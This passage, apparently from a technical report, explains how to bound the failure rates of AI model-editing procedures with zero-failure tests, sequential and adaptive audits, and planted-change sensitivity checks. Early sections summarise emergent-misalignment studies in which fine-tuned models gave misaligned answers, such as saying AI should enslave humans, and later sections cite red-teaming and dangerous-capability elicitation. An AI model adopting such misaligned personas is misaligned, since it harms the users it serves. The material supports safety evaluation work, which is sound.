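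In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) strengthened features linked to refusal in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. The model resisted more attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers, but it did worse on benchmarks unrelated to refusal. A likely reason is that steering also acts on harmless inputs, and the features behind refusal also contribute to other behaviour.

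In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

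Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training open models on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and training a single rank-one change was enough to produce the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues offer an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found features in GPT-4o that correspond to a misaligned character, and training on bad examples strengthened these features. A general change of character may be an easier way to fit the examples than a rule that applies only to code.

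The 20% and 40% are shares of answers, so they do not measure how often fine-tuning runs go wrong, and few people would train on harmful examples to repair a model. Still, a narrow change can alter behaviour that nobody would think to connect with the request, so controls drawn only from neighbouring subjects are not enough.

### What to expect from a new editor

Whether a near-zero failure rate is a reasonable starting belief depends on how severe the damage is, and for minor damage it usually isn't. An editor that inserts facts the way ROME does will probably change something else the model outputs about a prominent subject, so many such edits will fail unless the tolerance is generous.

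Severe side effects can be very rare. Even with a serious bug, ROME's rate of total collapse was between 0.1% and 0.4% on one large dataset, and correcting the code eliminated every collapse that the two groups had found. But KN often collapsed models with a single edit. These figures also count only collapse, so a model that had stopped refusing requests but still wrote fluent English would have passed the perplexity test.

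None of these rates transfers directly to an AI agent making safety repairs. The factual edits were mostly to models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues found that larger models lost performance more slowly under ROME. An agent can also test its work and withdraw a bad edit, which ROME cannot do. But an agent can fail in ways that a fixed algorithm would not, as when Qwen3.5-9B submitted an edit that cut its own accuracy to zero.

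The mechanism does carry over. Take Astra's repair of the looping model. If $a_j$ is how strongly an input activates column $j$, the repair changes a layer's output by

$$-6\,u\sum_j (u^T w_j)\,a_j$$

where the sum runs over the changed columns. Any input that activates those columns can be pushed along $u$, whether or not the model was about to loop. How much harm that does depends on what else the columns are for, and a tester can find out only by trying inputs that use them.

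## Counting clean trials: zero-failure tests and the rule of three

A zero-failure test is the simplest way to turn clean trials into a claim about an editor. The tester fixes the number of trials in advance, and the editor passes only if all of them are clean. The calculations below assume that the trials are independent and that the checks catch every unwanted change. Real tests don't fully meet either assumption, so they usually need more trials.

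### From a claimed rate to a number of trials

An editor with failure rate $p$ gets through one trial cleanly with probability $1-p$, and through $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. Suppose the tester wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the claimed rate $p_0$. An editor that is worse than claimed must then have at most a 5% chance of passing. The hardest such editor to catch is one whose rate is barely above $p_0$, so for a general confidence level $C$ the tester needs

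$$(1-p_0)^n \le 1-C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p_0)}$$

For a claimed rate of 1% and 95% confidence, this is 2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.07, so the test needs 299 trials.

| Claimed rate | Trials for 90% confidence | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about one and a half times as many trials, whereas claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. The 300 edits in the running example are just enough to claim a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

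Engineers use the same formula to certify products. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies it to software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-checkout tills, where the failure that matters is mistaking a child for an adult. The paper treats it as a rule of thumb because the formula assumes every trial is equally likely to fail, but the software is more likely to misjudge a 17-year-old than a 12-year-old.

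Even when requests to a model editor vary in difficulty, the test still limits the average failure rate over the requests it included. If request $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the chance of a clean record is the product of the terms $1-p_i$, which is at most $(1-\bar p)^n$, where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. However, this average can be low even if a small group of requests nearly always fails, as happened with ROME's bug.

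### The rule of three

The same equation can be solved for the failure rate instead of the number of trials. After $n$ clean trials, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = -2.9957$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{2.9957}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, usually cited to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule when a paper reports no complications, or when they have not yet seen a disaster themselves.

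The rule is slightly conservative. For 10 clean trials it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. For 30 it gives 10% against 9.5%, and for 300 it gives 1% against 0.994%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result increasingly conservative. Suppose a user plans to repair one model with editor A and another with editor B, and each editor has 300 clean trials. Adding the two 1% bounds gives an upper bound of 2% on the chance that at least one repair goes wrong. But pairing each of A's trials with one of B's gives 300 clean pairs, which put the upper bound on that same chance at 1%.

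For someone planning $m$ future edits, the number of trials is just as easy to find. If the user will accept a chance $\delta$ of any failure, the claimed rate satisfies $\ln(1-p_0) = \ln(1-\delta)/m$. Putting that into the formula gives

$$n = m\,\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-\delta)}$$

For 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in future use is at most 5%, the test needs 58.4 clean trials per future edit. That means 1,169 trials for 20 edits and 58,404 for 1,000. The ratio is so large because the test has to be long enough that a bad editor would almost certainly have failed in it, while the planned use has to be short enough that the same editor would almost certainly finish without a failure. Someone who would accept an even chance of a failure needs only 4.3 trials per future edit.

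### Good editors often fail

The test can also fail a good editor. An editor with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the claimed 1% limit, passes the 299-trial test only 74% of the time ($0.999^{299} \approx 0.74$). To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 0.035%, or one failure in 2,800 edits.

A single failure is therefore weak evidence that an editor is bad, and it can even count in the editor's favour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possible rates of harmful answers, 1% and 0.5%, in a test of 520 prompts. One harmful answer favours the lower rate, because a rate of 1% would produce about five on average.

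A tester can allow for this by permitting a failure or two in a longer test. If the editor may fail once, the condition becomes

$$(1-p_0)^n + n\,p_0\,(1-p_0)^{n-1} \le 1-C$$

where the second term is the chance of exactly one failure. For a claimed rate of 1% at 95% confidence, this takes 473 trials.

| Plan | Passes if the true rate is 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 trials, no failures | 5% | 22% | 74% |
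| 473 trials, at most one | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 628 trials, at most two | 5% | 39% | 97% |

All three plans protect the user equally well against an editor that fails 1% of the time. The longer ones are less likely to reject good editors, so a company that expects the occasional minor failure should probably choose one of them. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues prefer to allow no failures, partly because their tests are easy to repeat and partly because an allowed failure may be either a fault in the software or a bad photograph in the test set. For model editing, an allowance makes more sense for minor changes than for severe ones, since few users would want an editor that had destroyed a model in testing, even if the plan allowed one failure.

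The tester has to choose the plan before starting. Suppose a tester begins the 299-trial test, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 473 trials, hoping for no more. An editor with a 1% failure rate then has a 7.6% chance of passing overall, up from 5%. If the tester is also willing to continue to 628 trials after a second failure, that chance rises to about 9%.

### Twenty-four successful Shuttle flights

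Challenger was lost 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, on what would have been the 25th Space Shuttle mission, according to NASA's *STS-51L*. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report of the commission that investigated, the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by management.

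Twenty-four flights without a loss put the 95% upper bound on the chance of loss per flight at about 12%, well above both estimates. The chance of 24 successes in a row is 79% if the risk is 1 in 100 and 99.98% if it is 1 in 100,000, so the record was only weak evidence for one estimate over the other. To support management's figure of 1 in 100,000 from flights alone, NASA would have needed almost 300,000 successes in a row, which is 820 years of daily launches.

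Even the engineers were too optimistic. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a later NASA analysis, recalculated the risk of the early flights using what the agency had learned over 30 years of flying. collectSPACE, a space news site, reports the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. At those rates, the chance of surviving the first 24 flights was about 7%, so NASA had been lucky, but not extremely lucky. The recalculated risk was just under the bound the rule of three would have given.

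Feynman also objected to what officials accepted as success. On some earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the designers never intended the seals to erode. Because those flights returned safely, officials took them as evidence that some erosion was acceptable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

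NASA did something similar with the main engines. The US aviation regulator counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA had found many cracks, but it counted only blades that broke completely, so it could maintain that no engine had failed. A company testing a model editor could do the same by loosening its tolerance after the first bad result. It should keep the original tolerance and also report edits that barely stayed within it, since 300 clean trials with 20 near misses are much less reassuring than 300 with none.

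### Where testing runs out

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test flight software to aviation's standard, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. That probability corresponds to a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

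Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why anyone would require a rate as low as one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime. They then ask what a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should believe after a period without failures. Under their way of representing that ignorance, the odds are even that the software will run for the same length of time again without failing, so even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion already observed. In the running example, the same reasoning gives about even odds that the next 300 edits will all be clean.

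Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can also require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation standard after programmers removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

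Littlewood and Strigini saw diminishing returns in testing a military command and control system. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated mean time to failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Faults that show up often tend to get fixed first, so the remaining ones are rare and slow to find, and removing them improves reliability little.

A zero-failure test needs 299,572 clean trials to support a claimed rate of 0.001% for severe damage. A shorter record helps little because, as Kaur calculated, it barely distinguishes a very low failure rate from one twice as high. Three hundred clean trials favour 0.5% over 1% by a factor of 4.5, but favour 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.16. Even 100,000 clean trials, which Kaur takes as a practical limit, cannot shift the odds by a factor of two when the higher rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur compared eight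 suites of AI safety tests with this standard and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Model editing has one advantage over flight control. Butler and Finelli found that very low failure rates are testable for a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, it would take an average of 16 days of testing to reach the first failure at the aviation standard. If the system receives ten inputs a second, reaching that failure would take more than a million years.

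A company might edit its models only a few dozen times a year, so it doesn't need failure rates as low as aviation's. But trials can be slow. Astra's best repair of Qwen took about 20 hours. At that pace, the 1,169 trials for 20 future edits would take 2.7 years on one machine, or ten days on 100. On 100 machines, the 58,404 trials for 1,000 edits would take 16 months, which is expensive but not unreasonable, and the 299,572 trials for a severe rate of 0.001% would take almost seven years.

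### Patching, retesting and picking winners

A clean record is more robust to flexible stopping than most statistics. Suppose the company in the running example had not planned its 300 trials in advance but kept testing until the money ran out. If every trial was clean, the 1% bound still holds. A bound that low requires 299 clean trials in a row from the start, and an editor with a 1% failure rate will produce them only 5% of the time, whatever the tester decides afterwards.

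All this changes if the count can restart. Suppose an editor fails, its makers patch it, and they begin the 299-trial test again. If the patches do nothing and the true rate stays at 1%, the chance of passing within ten attempts is

$$1-(1-0.99^{299})^{10} \approx 40\%$$

This doesn't take many trials, because each attempt ends at its first failure. Ten attempts take fewer than 1,000 trials on average. A company that continues until it gets 299 clean trials in a row will need about 1,900 on average. The final record will then look exactly like that of an editor that passed the first time.

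The patches may work, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can also introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system. They see no way to gain high confidence in the fix except running the new version for a long time without failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, likewise recommend retesting whatever a change affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply. Clean trials from before the patch therefore shouldn't count towards the new version. The failed attempts should stay in the report, because the user needs to know how many chances the editor had.

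Making the test stricter for each new attempt limits the overall risk of wrongly passing a version. The tester can allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing the first version, 1.25% for the second, 0.625% for the third, and so on. These add up to less than 5% however many attempts there are. For a claimed failure rate of 1%, the first version needs 368 clean trials, the second 437 and the third 505, so each retry adds about 69 trials.

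Choosing among several editors creates the same problem as retrying one. Suppose a company tests 20 versions, which might differ only in a setting such as how strongly an edit pushes against an unwanted direction. If each has a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes a 299-trial test is 64%. In a study of age-estimation software, Ivrissimtzis and colleagues chose the age threshold after the test, setting it just high enough that every child was classified correctly. They acknowledge that this can make the software look more reliable than it would with a threshold fixed in advance. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of a false pass by the number of candidates. With 20 versions, each would need 597 clean trials instead of 299.

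*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines how many failed attempts by an AI agent show that it is unlikely to complete a dangerous task. It makes the general point that testers who choose the number of trials or the rule for passing after seeing results need a new calculation for the whole procedure. A user judging a clean record should therefore ask for every trial of every version, ideally with a plan that the company wrote before testing began.

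### Tests that permit looking at the results

Some tests let the tester look after every trial and carry on after a failure without any such penalty. They go back to the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. It is easiest to understand as a bet. Suppose the claimed rate is 1% and the company believes that its editor's true rate is 0.1%. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each trial:

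- after a clean trial, multiply the stake by $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.009
- after a failure, multiply it by $0.001/0.01$, or 0.1

The editor passes if the stake ever reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 1%, the average multiplier is $0.99 \times (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1$. The stake therefore doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A higher failure rate makes passing even less likely. This limit holds no matter when or why the tester stops.

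With no failures, the stake reaches 20 after 332 trials, 33 more than the fixed test needs, but a failure no longer ends the test. Each failure adds about 254 clean trials to the number required, so an editor that fails once can still pass after 587 trials. An editor with a true failure rate of 0.1% will eventually pass, after about 445 trials on average. The tester will normally also set a level at which to give up, because a bad editor could otherwise keep the test running forever.

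Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, apply the same mathematics to claims that an AI model can't do something dangerous. They restate such a claim as "the model succeeds in fewer than a fraction $p_0$ of attempts", which has the same form as a claim about an editor, with successful attempts in place of unwanted changes. They report that when a model lacks the capability, a sequential test can offer equally strong protection with up to 40% fewer trials on average. They also find that several widely cited evaluations were too small for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

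A 40% saving isn't possible on the 299 trials of a zero-failure test. If a test passed an editor after, say, 200 clean trials, an editor with a failure rate of 1% would pass 13% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove a more general version of this limit, which covers tests that adapt to earlier results. The savings must be relative to longer fixed tests, such as those that allow a few failures. *agent-risk (2026)*, on assessing changes to AI agents, finds that Wald's tests approach the theoretical minimum amount of testing as the permitted error rates fall.

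### Letting earlier results choose the next trial

A good tester who sees an edit go slightly wrong will want to try similar edits. This finds problems faster, but it changes what the trials can show. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) worked out what an auditor can conclude after picking each test case based on earlier results. With an ordinary significance test, an auditor who keeps checking the result is certain to find a "significant" failure eventually, even in a system that has none. They therefore use running stakes like the one above, which they call e-processes, and run two bets.

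The first bet is against the system. It pays off if the system performs below a set standard on some group of inputs that makes up at least, say, 5% of its use. If the stake reaches 20, the auditor has shown a weakness in the system. The second bet is against the auditor and pays off if the auditor's search keeps failing to find a weak group. If that stake reaches 20, the system passes this audit.

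The two bets differ in how soon they can end. The auditor can demonstrate a weakness at any time but has to set a search budget in advance. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used up that budget, because the rest of the search might still reveal a weakness.

They tried the method on a language model that extracted facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Overall, the model agreed with human readers 88% of the time, above the standard of 83%, but its accuracy in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The adaptive auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones and demonstrated the weakness with fewer notes than auditors that followed a fixed plan. In a separate simulation, an auditor given the location of the weakness at the start needed only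 15 to 25 cases.

Numbers that small are possible because the weak groups fail so often. ROME's bug would have been just as easy to expose. About a third of the requests that began with a common one-word subject collapsed GPT-2-XL, so trying ten of them would have given a 98% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

Passing an adaptive audit is strong evidence only if the auditor is good at finding failures. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, systems with a real weakness often passed when the auditor followed a fixed plan that was poor at finding it. Because an adaptive auditor deliberately searches for failures, the results can't be used to estimate the average failure rate. Someone testing a model editor will probably want to run two kinds of trial and record them separately: 299 or more requests drawn at random from the intended use, to support a claim that the failure rate is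 at most 1%, and a search for the requests most likely to make the editor fail.

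## Testing each edited model well enough to call it clean

The previous section's calculations assumed that the checks catch every unwanted change. Real checks can miss some, and the number missed depends on the prompts the tester gives each edited model and on who grades the answers.

### How many prompts to use

Suppose an edit leaves a model with a behaviour that appears on a fraction $q$ of the prompts users send. If the tester draws $k$ prompts at random from the same kind of use, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

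$$1-(1-q)^k$$

| Share of prompts affected ($q$) | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

This has the same form as the formula for clean trials, so the rule of three also applies. If 1,000 prompts produce no misbehavior, the 95% upper bound on $q$ is about 0.3%. That bound applies to how often one edited model misbehaves, not to the procedure's failure rate $p$, since each edit still counts as one trial.

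The more prompts a model will answer, the rarer the behaviours its checks need to find. A check of 1,000 prompts would probably miss a behaviour that affects one prompt in 10,000, but a model that answers 100,000 prompts a day would show that behaviour about ten times daily.

The formula also assumes that a grader can recognise the behaviour from a single answer, as when a model gives instructions for making a weapon. One wrong answer isn't enough to show a small drop in accuracy, because even an undamaged model gets some answers wrong. To detect such a drop, the tester has to compare average accuracy, using the standard error given earlier.

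### Asking the same prompts again

With random sampling, a prompt that produced a safe answer once may produce an unsafe one later. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) describes a method, APST, that gives a model the same prompts many times. The method is based on how engineers stress electronic parts to make faults appear sooner.

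Broadwater took 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories, and first collected three answers to each. Another language model graded the answers. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978, so they looked about equally safe. When Broadwater collected 100 answers to each prompt, 7.8% of GPT-OSS's answers failed, compared with 19.5% of Gemma's.

Extra answers to the same prompts shouldn't move an average that far, so this is a weaker case for repetition than it looks. Broadwater's scale gives 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for one that fails to refuse clearly, and 0 for a harmful or incoherent one. Given the mix of answers Gemma gave in the longer test, its expected score in the shorter one is about 0.88. Something else probably differed between the two tests, perhaps the grading.

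Repeating each prompt many times reveals prompts that fail only occasionally. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 97% chance of producing three answers without a failure, but only a 37% chance of producing 100. For all four models that Broadwater tested, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the longer test.

New prompts are at least as good as repeats if the tester only wants to catch a rare behaviour. Suppose 1% of prompts always trigger the behaviour and the rest never do. Ninety prompts have a 60% chance of including one that triggers it, however many times the tester repeats them, while 9,000 different prompts would almost certainly include one. If every prompt triggers the behaviour 1% of the time, both plans will find it. Repetition makes more sense when good prompts are scarce, as with carefully written controls, or when the tester wants to know how often each prompt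 triggers the behaviour.

Sampling settings also affect the measured failure rate. GPT-OSS's rate fell from about 8% to 3% as Broadwater increased the randomness of its answers. Turning off random sampling, as von Csefalvay and colleagues did, makes two models easier to compare, but the results can be misleading if people will use the model with sampling on. A vague definition of failure can also be misleading. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, and if only harmful answers count, the rates are 1.3% for GPT-OSS and 5.4% for Gemma.

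Prompts are usually cheap compared with edits. Broadwater put the cost of generating and grading 11,250 answers from a model of this kind at about $0.95. At that price, giving 3,000 prompts to each of 300 edited models would cost about $76. If an agent takes hours to make each edit, using fewer prompts saves very little.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Even 3,000 prompts are few compared with the number a popular model receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict what behaviour a much larger number would elicit. Its method starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Among prompts that have not yet produced the behaviour, this probability can range from one in a million to far above zero.

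The method uses only the ten riskiest prompts in the test. It converts each elicitation probability $P$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln P)$$

and fits a straight line through those ten scores, of the form

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

where $1/n$ is the share of prompts that score at least $\psi$. Extending the line gives a forecast for the riskiest prompt among a larger number.

As a made-up example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the line implies that it should shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

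Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts per substance, so they could check each forecast against a larger set. Across all settings, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, whereas a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

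That is accurate enough for a warning but not for a guarantee. Forecasts based on ten prompts are sensitive to which ten are in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users send different kinds of prompts from those tested. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test set.

Someone checking an edit can make the forecast for both the original and the edited model, using the same prompts. If the forecast probability of harmful answers rises faster for the edited model, the edit has probably weakened something, even if every answer in the test was a refusal. People who edit weights can compute the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model, whereas 100 sampled answers are too few to distinguish a one-in-a-million probability from zero. They have to name the behaviour first, so the method won't find damage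 that nobody thought of.

### Looking where failures cluster

Rare errors are often easier to find than their overall rate suggests, because the same few inputs cause most of them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) turned school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. It took a majority vote over several attempts at each version, which removes one-off slips. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came when the recipe's ratio had a 1 for the water, which led the model to needlessly convert cups to teaspoons.

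Their procedure, called the cross-entropy method, learns where to look. It starts by drawing versions of a problem evenly, then makes the names and numbers that appeared in failures more likely in the next round, and repeats this for ten rounds. A sample chosen this way contains far too many failures, so the final estimate corrects for it:

$$\text{failure rate} \approx \frac{w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Nx_N}{N}$$

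Here $N$ is the number of versions tested, and $x_i$ is 1 if the model fails on the $i$-th of them and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is how often that version would come up in an even draw, divided by how often it comes up in the test. If the test makes a version 50 times as common as in an even draw, a failure on it counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

This method gave equally precise estimates with up to 156 times fewer test inputs than sampling evenly, but the median reduction was about fivefold over the 17 combinations of model and template tested with the largest votes. It also distinguished models with similar accuracy. On one template, where every model was right more than 99.9% of the time, Qwen's failure rate was 0.061% and gpt-oss's was 0.025%.

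The testing procedure adjusts based on the failures it finds, so a round with no failures leaves it unchanged. This limits its use for model editing. Kim and colleagues saw no failures for some combinations, and in those cases a million inputs gave only the ordinary bound for a test of that size. A tester whose edited model shows no failures is in the same position. It may help to identify risky inputs from earlier edits that went wrong and test new edits on them, but only if the new edits cause damage in the same places.

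### What missed changes do to the bound

Whatever prompts the tester chooses, the checks will miss some unwanted changes. Their sensitivity, written $Se$, is the probability that they detect an unwanted change that is present. A trial then shows a failure only if the edit causes an unwanted change and the checks catch it, which happens with probability $p \times Se$. In the zero-failure formula, the claimed rate $p_0$ therefore becomes $p_0 \times Se$:

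$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p_0\,Se)}$$

The rule of three changes in the same way, so after $n$ clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/(n \times Se)$.

| Sensitivity of the checks | Trials needed to claim 1% | Bound from 300 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 373 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 598 | 2.0% |
| 20% | 1,497 | 5.0% |
| 10% | 2,995 | 9.9% |

If the company in the running example used checks that catch half of all unwanted changes, its 300 clean edits support a bound of about 2%, not 1%. Readers couldn't tell this from the record alone. Poor checks make a clean record easier to get, so a company that reports a clean record without evidence of its checks' sensitivity has left out information needed to calculate the bound.

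Vets worked this out for surveys that certify a herd or region as free of a disease. In 1998, Cameron and Baldock, in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, observed that most such surveys had assumed a perfect test, an unlimited population, or both, assumptions that almost never hold. Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, gives the same formula as above, with the share of infected animals in place of the claimed rate. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from APHIS, the US government's animal health service, gives an example in which a vet needs to sample 33 animals to detect a disease that infects 10% of a large herd, using a test that catches 86% of infected animals. With a perfect test, about 29 would be enough.

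The survey designers also had to deal with false alarms. Green's *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* reworks Cameron and Baldock's example of a herd of 265 animals in which foot-and-mouth disease, if present, would infect at least 30%. With a perfect test, sampling nine animals would be enough. With a test that is wrong for 2% of infected animals and 2% of healthy ones, the survey must sample 14 and allow one positive result. APHIS prefers to confirm each positive with further tests, and acknowledges that this lowers sensitivity. Repeating a suspicious trial of a model editor also lowers sensitivity.

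The parallel is useful for another reason. A survey of a region has two levels, because vets choose farms and then choose animals on each farm. Its sensitivity for an infected farm covers both the chance of sampling no infected animals and the chance that the test misses one. An edited model is like a farm, and its prompts are like the animals. If a grader recognises the behaviour in a fraction $s$ of the answers that show it, the sensitivity of the whole trial is

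$$Se = 1-(1-s\,q)^k$$

A trial with 1,000 prompts and a grader that recognises 80% of bad answers has a 55% chance of catching a behaviour that affects one prompt in 1,000, and an 8% chance if the behaviour affects one in 10,000. Anyone reporting a trial's sensitivity therefore has to state the kind of change and what share of prompts it affects.

This also gives a way to divide a budget between edits and prompts. Suppose producing one edit costs as much as $r$ prompts. With a perfect grader, the tester gets the lowest bound for the money by choosing $k$ so that

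$$e^{qk} = 1 + qk + qr$$

If an edit costs the same as running 10,000 prompts, and the tester wants to catch behaviour that affects one prompt in 1,000, the best choice is to run about 2,600 prompts on each edited model. This will catch about 93% of such behaviour, and the rest of the money is better spent on more edits.

### Planting changes to measure sensitivity

The formula for $Se$ depends on $q$ and $s$, which nobody knows in advance. A more direct approach is to plant known changes and count how many the checks find. Someone who did not write the checks deliberately damages some copies of the target models and mixes them with ordinary edited models. The checks then run as usual, and whoever interprets the results should not know which models have planted changes.

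If the checks find all $N$ planted changes, the 95% lower bound on their sensitivity is the value at which $Se^N = 0.05$. For 20 out of 20, this is

$$0.05^{1/20} \approx 86\%$$

so even a perfect score leaves room for the checks to miss one change in seven. If they find 18 of 20, the lower bound is 72%. To show a sensitivity of at least 95%, they would have to find 59 out of 59.

Dividing the company's bound by 86% gives about 1.2%. However, the bounds on sensitivity and the failure rate each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so together they give only 90% confidence. Allowing each a 2.5% chance of error restores 95% confidence, with a sensitivity of at least 83% and a failure rate of at most about 1.5%. This method is cautious. Green instead averages over the plausible values of sensitivity, and finds in a small cattle-style survey that uncertainty about sensitivity increases the required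 sample size only modestly.

The planted changes must resemble the damage that the editor might do. Almost any checks would catch 20 models that produce garbled text, so a more informative test would plant several kinds of damage, each at several strengths. For example, the tester could remove a tenth of the direction behind refusal, then progressively more. Knowing the strength below which the checks start to miss changes is more useful than a single overall detection rate.

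### An automated search for side effects

Fixed checks find only the kinds of damage someone thought to test for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that looks for unexpected changes, and measured how well it finds planted ones (*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*).

The pipeline sorts prompts into groups on similar subjects, called contexts, and has both the original and the changed model answer them. For each context, a language model reads about 20 answers from each model and writes a hypothesis about how the two differ, such as "Model 2 answers from a Hindu perspective". A second language model gets the hypothesis and new, unlabeled answers from both models, and scores how well each answer fits the description of Model 1. If the scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for testing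 many hypotheses, the hypothesis counts as validated. The pipeline then groups the validated hypotheses into themes for a person to read. It costs about nine cents per hypothesis to run.

Pope and colleagues planted changes by instructing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to answer as a particular kind of person. They used 36 personas, including a music lover, a narcissist and an opponent of immigration, and ran the pipeline four times on each. Each run covered 35 contexts on subjects other than the persona's own. They counted the persona as recovered if at least one context produced a validated hypothesis that another language model judged to match the persona.

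The pipeline recovered the persona in all 144 runs. If these were 144 independent tests, they would show a sensitivity of at least 98%. But most of the variation in how widely a persona showed up came from the persona, and almost none from the run. Counting the runs as 36 tests is safer and gives a lower bound of 92%.

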